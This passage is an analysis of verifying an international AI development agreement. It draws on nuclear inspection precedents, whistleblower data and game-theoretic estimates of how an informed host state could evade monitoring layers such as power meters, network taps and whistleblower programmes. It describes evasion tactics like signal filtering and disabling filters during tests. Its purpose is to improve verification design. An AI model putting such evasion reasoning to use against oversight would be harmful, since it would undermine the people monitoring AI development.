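An honest host's secrecy can keep an inspector from finding weaknesses. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site in which Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts did not give them the building's plans and could not tell them how the weapon containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on those containers. They also wondered whether the host could fake the measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

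Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that states work out why each piece of information is secret, since some of it might be safe to exchange. A host could reveal part of a building's security arrangements and then change them to make up for the disclosure. An AI host might similarly show inspectors its power equipment and wiring without revealing anything about its models. This would remove much of the host's advantage in knowing the weaknesses of its buildings, provided the plans were complete and the host reported later changes.

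Inspectors can also find some weaknesses by testing equipment where they will use it. Before a New START inspection, they could check a detector they had brought by placing a small radioactive source against it, and they accepted it only if its sensitivity was within about 15% of the laboratory figure. The Trilateral Initiative planned to use plutonium samples, some that should pass each test and some that should fail, to show that the instrument could tell them apart. MacArthur and colleagues point out that such tests are hard to keep blind, because the host controls the building and would probably know which sample was being tested.

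For an AI agreement, the host could run an agreed training job in each building while the inspector watched the meter. In the earlier power-meter example, the meter would detect all five separate runs 82% of the time in an ordinary building but only 3% of the time in one that filters the signal. The test would take some computing time, and an honest host would learn little about its building that it couldn't measure itself. A dishonest host might switch off the filtering equipment for the day, so the inspector would also have to check that the building was operating normally.

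Design flaws are harder to find, because somebody has to think of a way to defeat the device. Geelhood (2001) lists private tests of duplicate equipment as one way to authenticate a detection system. The IAEA also has outside specialists look for vulnerabilities in its safeguards equipment. Outsiders are less likely to share the designers' assumptions. Cankaya published his draft partly so that outsiders could find mistakes in it before anyone built a prototype.

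Joint red-teaming, in which both sides' experts attack the same device, would bring in more skill and make both sides more likely to believe the results. But the host would also learn of every weakness the team found. The inspector could avoid this by testing alone, but the host might then doubt the results or suspect that the inspector was looking for ways to spy.

Disclosing a flaw does less harm if the host already knows about it. The host probably knows about a fault in its own building, so the inspector loses little by discussing it. The host may not know about a flaw in the inspector's processor, so the inspector would rather repair it before disclosing it. But keeping a flaw secret without repairing it only helps for a while. If the host has a 20% chance each year of finding the flaw by itself, there is a 49% chance that it will know within three years.

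Repairs are difficult to keep secret too. If the host may examine every new model for 30 days, as under New START, it can compare the new version with the old one and work out what the inspector changed. The flawed version would still be in use during that month. The parties could avoid this delay by certifying two or three different designs at the start. The inspector could then switch designs at once without explaining why, although the host would have more designs to study in advance.

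Joint testing is most useful before the equipment goes into service, when there are no violations for a flaw to hide and the designers can still change any part of it. After that, the inspector could keep testing privately and tell the host about each flaw after replacing the affected devices. A third party could test for both sides, but it would hold a list of weaknesses that either side might try to steal.

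### Staff who know of a weakness

An engineer at the data centre may know that a meter is faulty and be willing to tell the inspectors. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them, using 30 cases chosen at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries.

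At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of all the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. Similar staff at a data centre could tell an inspector what no sensor would detect, such as why managers had moved a meter or asked for a particular repair.

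They would be taking a serious risk. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers. The ranges reflect cases in which the facts were unclear. Four people, three of whom worked for private companies, received death threats. An engineer who exposed a government's secret project might face prison, and an international inspectorate could do little to help if the engineer could not leave the country.

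Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, legal protection, visas for foreign whistleblowers and a reward of perhaps 10% to 30% of any resulting fine. These measures suit violations better than weaknesses. A faulty meter leads to no fine if nobody has exploited it yet, so the inspectorate would need to offer a fixed payment. An engineer who finds the fault might also see no reason to report it, since at least 87% of the people in the sample acted partly for moral reasons and a faulty meter may not look like wrongdoing. A duty to report faults, with no penalty for honest ones, could make reporting them part of the job.

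An engineer who first reports a weakness to a manager could alert the host to something it had not noticed. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation, although more than 80% had gone to an outsider by their last report. Reports may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a secret training run might take only several months.

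None of these figures gives the probability that someone would report a secret AI project. Beri and Baker included only cases in which the whistleblower succeeded and became well known, so they could not count cases where nobody spoke up or where someone did and nothing happened. The same 30 successes could have come from 60 comparable cases of wrongdoing, a success rate of 50%, or from 3,000, a rate of 1%. Nearly three-quarters of the cases also took place in the United States, where whistleblowers' legal protection and access to the press may be much better than in some of the countries an AI agreement would have to cover.

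## Estimating detection against an informed host

The worked examples so far used assumed figures, such as a two-thirds chance that a layer is sound. A real inspectorate would have to estimate such figures for layers that nobody has tested under a treaty, and for AI it would have little to start from. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check that states are obeying limits on AI research, but it ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, not by how often they would detect a violation. Nuclear analysts have worked on the problem for longer, because the IAEA has to look for secret facilities as well as inspect declared ones.

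### Four ways to estimate a miss probability

Listner and colleagues needed the probability that each step in their path analysis would go undetected, including steps in secret facilities. As a starting point for discussion, they suggest four ways to estimate it.

The simplest way to estimate detection probability is by *analogy*. Inspectors who use every available measure in a declared nuclear facility can reach a detection probability of 90%. The method assumes that they would also detect 90% of secret facilities if they used every measure suited to finding them, such as studying open sources. If they used only half the measures, the assumed figure would fall to 45%. Listner and colleagues admit that validating these numbers is hardly possible. The halving rule also conflicts with the product rule they use elsewhere to combine measures. Under the product rule, two independent sets of measures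 that each detected 45% of facilities would together detect about 70%, not 90%.

The Bayesian approach starts with the signs that a nuclear activity tends to leave. Experts estimate how often each sign appears with and without the activity, and inspectors raise an alarm when the evidence makes the activity likely enough. A simulation then shows how often they would miss a real facility.

The estimated detection rate can depend heavily on the inspectors' initial suspicion. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of states with a secret facility and 10% of states without one, and inspectors raise an alarm once they are 25% sure that a state has a facility. If they start with a 5% suspicion, the sign raises it to about 30%, so they raise the alarm and detect 80% of facilities. If they start with a 2% suspicion, the sign raises it only to 14%, so they never raise the alarm and detect none. Treating all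 states equally would require the same initial suspicion for each, which Listner and colleagues say hardly reflects reality.

The *frequentist* approach counts past cases and divides the number of missed violations by the total. Listner and colleagues warn that there are few cases to count. Three detections and no known misses would give an estimated detection probability of 100%, but inspectors who detected only 37% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three. Missed violations are also less likely to be counted. In the earlier example of twenty states, where half the deceptions succeeded but most of the successes stayed secret, this method would give a miss probability of 10% instead of 50%.

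The *process* approach divides the inspectors' analysis into the five stages of intelligence work: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on the results. It assumes that errors at different stages are independent and that an error at any stage causes the inspectors to miss the violation. With a 5% chance of error at each stage, they would miss about 23% of violations.

| Approach | What the figure averages over | Whether the host can respond |
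|---|---|---|
| Analogy | All secret facilities, as if they resembled declared ones | No |
| Bayesian | Possible combinations of signs, weighted by experts' estimates | Only if the experts have already allowed for concealment |
| Frequentist | Past states, methods and inspectors | Only as past hosts responded to past checks |
| Process | Ordinary errors at each stage of analysis | No |

A host's response could make any of these figures wrong. In the Bayesian example, if the host hid the sign so well that it appeared only 20% of the time, detection would fall from 80% to 20%, but the simulation would still give 80% until the experts changed their estimates. In the process example, if the host left so few traces that collection failed half the time, the overall miss probability would rise from 23% to 59%.

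The path-analysis game lets the state choose its path, but the miss probabilities are averages that stay the same whatever the state knows. Estimating them more accurately would not solve this problem.

### Starting from the host's choices

Brown and Cox argued publicly about the same problem in terrorism with Ezell, a risk analyst who had defended the standard method. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have.

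They recommend using an *uncertainty set*, which contains every probability of attack consistent with what the defender knows. The defender then chooses the protection whose worst result across this set is least bad.

In the earlier example, an attacker has two plans, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. The defender can protect one target heavily or both lightly. If the attacker can learn nothing more, it will choose the 60% plan, so the defender should put everything into protecting that target. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the 60% plan will work, it will switch to the other plan 40% of the time. Heavy protection of the first target would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while light protection of both would save 576,000. The defender should therefore protect both if it knows the attacker could have checked, even without knowing what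 the attacker found.

An inspectorate could apply this idea in five steps:

1. List the routes to a violation and the layers on each, and mark any layer that several routes share.
2. Describe each layer as a range of possible states, such as sound or broken, with a probability for each. Include flaws that could affect several layers at once.
3. State what the host may know about those states.
4. For each combination of states, work out the host's best choice given what it knows. Complying should be one of the options.
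5. Report the chance of detection if the host commits a violation, and separately the chance that an undetected violation takes place.

Three layers with two states each give only eight combinations. Twenty such layers give more than a million, which a computer can still handle.

### An example with a shared layer

A state wants to train a forbidden model. On route A, it disguises the training as permitted work in a declared data centre, where it has to evade the network taps (layer 1) and a whistleblower programme (layer 2). On route B, it trains the model in a secret building with no taps, where it has to evade the same whistleblower programme and also foreign intelligence agencies (layer 3).

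As in the earlier three-layer examples, each layer has a two-thirds chance of being sound (90% detection) and a one-third chance of being broken (no detection). A whistleblower programme might be broken because staff have no safe way to contact it. Each layer's detection rate averages 60%, so the averaged estimate for either route is 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

An informed host takes whichever route has the lower detection probability. The last column shows what it does if its deterrence threshold is 80%.

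| Layer 2 | Layers 1 and 3 | Probability | Detection probability on the weaker route | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Both sound | 8/27 | 99% | Complies |
| Sound | At least one broken | 10/27 | 90% | Complies |
| Broken | Both sound | 4/27 | 90% | Complies |
| Broken | At least one broken | 5/27 | 0% | Cheats |

If the host had to cheat in every case, the regime would catch it 76% of the time, 8 percentage points below the averaged estimate. A host that can choose to comply cheats in 5 of the 27 cases (18.5%), and the regime never catches it. Aumann and Lindell worried about this kind of selective cheating.

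An inspector that relied on the averages would predict no violations, because 84% is above the threshold. Even if it assumed that every host cheats, it would expect only 16% of cases to end in an undetected violation. The true figure is higher because the host can choose its route.

The same calculation shows which repairs are worth making.

| Change | Averaged estimate for routes A and B | Chance of an undetected violation |
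|---|---|---|
| None | 84% and 84% | 18.5% |
| Sound layers detect 99% instead of 90% | 88% and 88% | 18.5% |
| Layer 1 is certainly sound | 96% and 84% | 11.1% |
| Each layer is half as likely to be broken | 94% and 94% | 5.1% |
| Layer 2 is certainly sound | 96% and 96% | 0% |

Making working equipment more sensitive doesn't help here, because the host cheats only where the layers are broken. Halving each layer's chance of being broken lowers the chance of an undetected violation to 11 in 216. Making sure the shared layer works lowers it to zero, because the host would face at least a 90% chance of detection on either route and so would not cheat. These last two improvements look almost equally good when judged by the averaged estimates.

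Repairing layer 1 helps less because the host can still use route B when layers 2 and 3 are both broken. The inspector could also reduce the chance of an undetected violation to zero by guaranteeing that layers 1 and 3 are both sound, but that takes two repairs instead of one. If nobody can guarantee the whistleblower programme, the next best option would be a fourth layer that covers both routes. If that layer had the same one-third chance of being broken, it would lower the chance of an undetected violation to about 6%.

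### Hosts that know less

No real host knows the exact state of every layer, and several have misjudged what nuclear inspectors could find. An inspectorate that always assumed a fully informed host might therefore reject a useful agreement. Almost any regime has some combination of flaws that would let a violation through, and would look worthless if judged only by its worst combination.

The five steps avoid part of this problem by weighting each combination by its probability. They also allow for a host that knows less. Suppose the host tests each of the three layers once, and each test is right with probability q, like the signal in the two-route game. If q is 80%, a layer that appears broken really is broken two times out of three. A route on which both layers appear broken then has a 51% chance of detecting a violation, which is low enough to tempt a host with a threshold of 80% but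 not one with a threshold of 50%.

| Chance that each test is right | Undetected violations, 80% threshold | Undetected violations, 50% threshold | Undetected violations, 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 100% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |

The objection is therefore right about regimes with heavy penalties. With a threshold of 20%, the host would not be persuaded to cheat even by tests that are right nine times out of ten, so assuming perfect knowledge would be far too pessimistic. But at 80%, which is close to the averaged estimate, tests that are right only 56% of the time would be enough to tempt the host when both layers on a route appear broken.

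A partly informed host can be worse for the inspector than a fully informed one. Suppose a host with an 80% threshold knows the state of layers 1 and 3 but not of layer 2, the whistleblower programme. It cheats whenever layer 1 or layer 3 is broken, which happens in 15 of 27 cases, and faces a 60% chance of detection. Undetected violations then occur in 22.2% of all cases, compared with 18.5% for a fully informed host. If the host also knew the state of layer 2, it would comply in the ten of those 15 cases where that layer is sound.

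An inspector can still calculate a limit on undetected violations that holds whatever the host knows. Extra knowledge cannot hurt a host that has to cheat, because the host can always ignore it. The regime will therefore catch such a host at least 76% of the time, and undetected violations can occur in at most 24% of cases, whatever the host's threshold. A repair that made layer 2 certainly sound would lower the 24% limit to 6%.

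Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, support planning for a well-informed opponent in a related setting. Their defender places security teams at random, and the attacker watches a limited number of placements before choosing a target. They prove that if the attacker has made enough observations, the simpler plan of assuming it knows the exact odds protects the defender almost as well as a plan tailored to how much the attacker has seen.

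Blum and colleagues prove that, for one team that can protect one site, the loss is at most about 0.45 after the attacker has made 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000, on a scale from −1 to 1. The loss can be large if the attacker has seen few placements and each team covers very many sites. More importantly, the result requires a *zero-sum* game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. They give an example of a game that is not zero-sum in which the loss stays near 0.5 even after many observations. A treaty is usually not zero-sum either, because both sides may prefer compliance to a detected violation. Their attacker also learns only where the teams are likely to be, not which of them would fail to notice an attack.

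The defender sometimes knows more than the attacker. In *Securing a border under asymmetric information*, Sullivan, Morton and colleagues (2014) study where to put radiation sensors when the authorities probably have a more accurate picture than the smuggler does. An AI inspector might likewise know more than the host about its own sensors or a foreign intelligence service, even if the host knew more about the building. The list of what the host may know should therefore differ by layer.

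A host may also learn more after it has started to cheat. Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025) analyse attackers in a computer network who can change their path in response to the defences they meet, and show that defences planned without allowing for this can perform arbitrarily worse. If the host in the worked example could test the taps with a short, deniable training run and then move to the secret building, the inspector would have to add such options to the two fixed routes on its list.

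### Inputs that nobody can yet measure

Nobody knows the chance that each layer is broken. Tests on real equipment could narrow the estimates for taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red-teaming, and describe the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear. This uncertainty matters a great deal in the worked example, where the whistleblower programme is the layer both routes share, and no laboratory test can show whether an engineer would risk prison to report a secret project.

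An inspectorate that cannot settle on one probability can give a range. If it believes only that each layer's chance of being broken lies between one-sixth and one-third, the chance of an undetected violation by a fully informed host lies between 5.1% and 18.5%. A cautious inspectorate would plan for 18.5%.

How often flaws occur together is even harder to estimate, because testing each layer separately cannot measure it. The informed host would cheat in 33% of cases if all three layers always broke together, but never if exactly one were broken at any time, because every route would still have a working layer.

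The chance of detecting a secret data centre depends on its size, which the host chooses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that facilities with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is actively hiding them. With active concealment, inspectors could not rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A single detection probability would average over sizes that an informed host would avoid. Separate probabilities for small, medium and large facilities would be more useful, although nobody has measured those either.

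The inspector also cannot list a flaw that nobody on its side has imagined, so it can only assign some probability to one existing. If it guessed that there was a 5% chance of an unlisted weakness that let the host cheat without risk, its estimate of the chance of an undetected violation would rise from 18.5% to about 23%. If layer 2 were certain to be sound, the estimate would rise from zero to 5%, and repairing the known weaknesses could not lower it further.

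The deterrence threshold depends on what the host's leaders want and fear. Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, compared models of smugglers' decisions with real cases to see whether border scanners deter them. The conclusions were tentative, partly because there were few recorded cases of nuclear smuggling across borders. There are no cases of states deciding whether to break a verified AI treaty.

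The threshold may also change during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the later a secret project starts, the faster it could catch up with the leader. A project would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months if it began two years later. The other side would then have less time to respond, so deterrence would require more monitoring.

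After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the monitoring cost delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan presents the payoffs and other inputs as illustrative, not as estimates.

If such a change raised the host's threshold from 80% to 92% in the worked example, a 90% chance of detection would no longer deter it. A fully informed host would then cheat in 19 cases out of 27 instead of 5, even though every layer worked as well as before. The chance of an undetected violation would rise from 18.5% to 23.7%, just below the 24% limit.
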